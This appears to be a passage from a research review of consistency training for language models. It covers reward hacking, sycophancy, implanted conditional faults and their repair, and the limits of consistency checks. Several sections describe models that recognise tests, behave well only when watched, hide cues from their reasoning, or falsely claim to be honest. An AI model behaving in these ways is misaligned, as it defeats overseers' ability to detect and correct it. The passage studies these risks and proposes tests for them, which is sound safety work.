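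The distinction becomes less useful as models grow. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the same fault brittle in a small model and stable in a large one. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A developer would need to measure a fault's stability before training and show that the measurement predicts how training changes the fault.

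### Why earlier experiments succeeded

Consistency training had already reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks in ordinary models. Those models usually behaved well on plain prompts, so the training spread good behaviour to prompts with cues. Irpan and colleagues also filtered their data. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused in a plain prompt but answered in a jailbreak prompt. They warned that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Bias-augmented training then cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

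Africa and Mani give the same explanation for the difference. Their models were already sycophantic, so the target answers often contained the fault. This explains the results well for the methods that build training answers, but less well for the two cue methods. Their example of a plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and includes no user's answer for the model to agree with. The apparent loss of ability may explain more of the rise under the cue methods.

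*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the main study, shows that consistency training can also repair an implanted fault. It started with models that had learned harmful behaviour alongside an instruction asking for it. They behaved well without the instruction but badly when it was present. Bias-augmented training taught them to give their ordinary answers even with the instruction, and misbehaviour fell to near zero in three models. The fault was as artificial as Africa and Mani's, but each model still gave good answers without the instruction, which it could learn to copy.

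The repair was less complete under more hostile instructions. Gautam and Shah reported in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that the repaired models had misbehaviour rates of about 11% to 17% when a prompt told them to be malicious and evil. The original models, which had never had the implanted fault, averaged 60.1% with the same prompt.

Consistency training can make a fault worse even when the target answers are good. Gautam and colleagues also studied a Gemma model that writes increasingly distressed responses when a user keeps rejecting its work. Bias-augmented training reduced this behavior to near zero, but three methods that match the model's internal states made it worse than before training.

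### Would a strengthened fault resist correction?

Making a fault more common could make it harder to remove by reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model actually gives. Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that, when the training pressure is weak, the change in how often a behaviour appears is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀),

where β is the strength of the training, p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for answers with and without it. If a model flatters in 80% of its answers, p(1 − p) is 0.16. If consistency training has raised that to 98%, it is about 0.02, so the same reward initially corrects the fault only about one-eighth as fast.

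Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation, because developers can supply good answers that the model would never have produced. Africa and Mani recommend using supervised or reinforcement learning to remove stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then testing for faults again.

Existing results don't show that habits formed by consistency training are especially durable. Turpin and colleagues trained a model to ignore cues, but it lost the habit once it was rewarded for following them. That was a good habit, and the reward against it was strong, so a bad habit might last longer if the correction were weaker.

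A direct test would apply the same corrective training to two copies of a faulty model, one with consistency training and one without, and count the examples needed to repair each. It should include a third copy in which ordinary fine-tuning has made the fault as common as it is in the consistency-trained copy. Otherwise, the consistency-trained copy could look more resistant to repair only because it started with the fault at a higher rate.

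### A model that is consistent but unsafe

Sycophancy on a maths problem is easy to detect because anyone can check the answer. In an appendix to their position paper, Pres and colleagues discuss dangers that are harder to detect and argue that developers can manage them.

Consistency training may produce explanations that fool whoever judges them. If people's ratings supply the consistency score, a model can score well by writing explanations that merely sound right, because people are easily persuaded by a plausible rationale. Pres and colleagues reply that developers should use human feedback sparingly and not treat it as a gold standard.

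That reduces reliance on people but leaves open who should judge instead. Language models can be fooled too, as when the Self-CTRL jury unanimously accepted a rule that had nothing to do with the request. Pres and colleagues also suggest that the judge could share its weights with the model it is judging, as a stronger form of self-consistency. A mistaken belief could then affect both the explanation and the verdict. Running the model to see whether the explanation predicted its behaviour is safer, but can leave the model's reasons untested.

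Pres and colleagues also worry that strong pressure to be consistent could give a model a stable representation of itself. Learning one general account of what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it may be more efficient than learning thousands of separate facts about how it responds. The model might then connect what it knows about AI training and testing to its own situation, which could help it recognise tests and plan around them. Consistency doesn't require such a self-representation, but Pres and colleagues think one becomes more likely as the requirements grow stronger and broader.

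They reply that developers should test for deception, unexpected goals and awareness of being tested, and that a model that describes itself reliably should be easier to oversee. The tests are worth running, but they are least reliable in the most worrying case, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. The oversight argument is stronger, provided the model still describes itself accurately when it could gain by misreporting.

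Experiments so far have found little evidence of such a unified self-model. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, found that learning to explain single prompts did not help models describe their general tendencies. The objection therefore applies mostly to broader and stronger training than researchers have tried so far.

The most serious danger is that a model could pass every consistency check while following an unsafe policy, such as behaving well only when it expects to be watched. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to explain itself faithfully "might simply report its deceptive intent", and note that models have reported their own misalignment before. But models that report their faults when asked are not hiding them. A deceptive model could claim to be honest, behave honestly in every case the trainers examine, and earn the full reward for consistency.

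They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain if the checks cover a rich enough set of situations. This is true of deception that appears in those situations, but if the training examples miss a rare trigger for misbehavior, training will reward the model for falsely claiming that it never misbehaves.

Training can also make a fault harder to see. If a model is trained to respond to a prompt containing a cue with the same reasoning and answer it gives without the cue, it may learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning while still being influenced by it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) proposes matching only how often a behaviour occurs across prompts, which puts less pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning.

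Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault that serves a goal. On their account, consistency training would tend to strengthen it. Gautam and colleagues' repair suggests that the training could also reduce deception, by extending a model's good behaviour to the situations in which it misbehaves. However, they knew the instruction that triggered the fault, and developers facing a deceptive model probably wouldn't know the trigger. To test whether the training helps in that case, researchers could implant a fault that appears only when the prompt suggests that nobody is watching. One team would apply consistency training without knowing the trigger, and another would measure whether the fault grows or shrinks.
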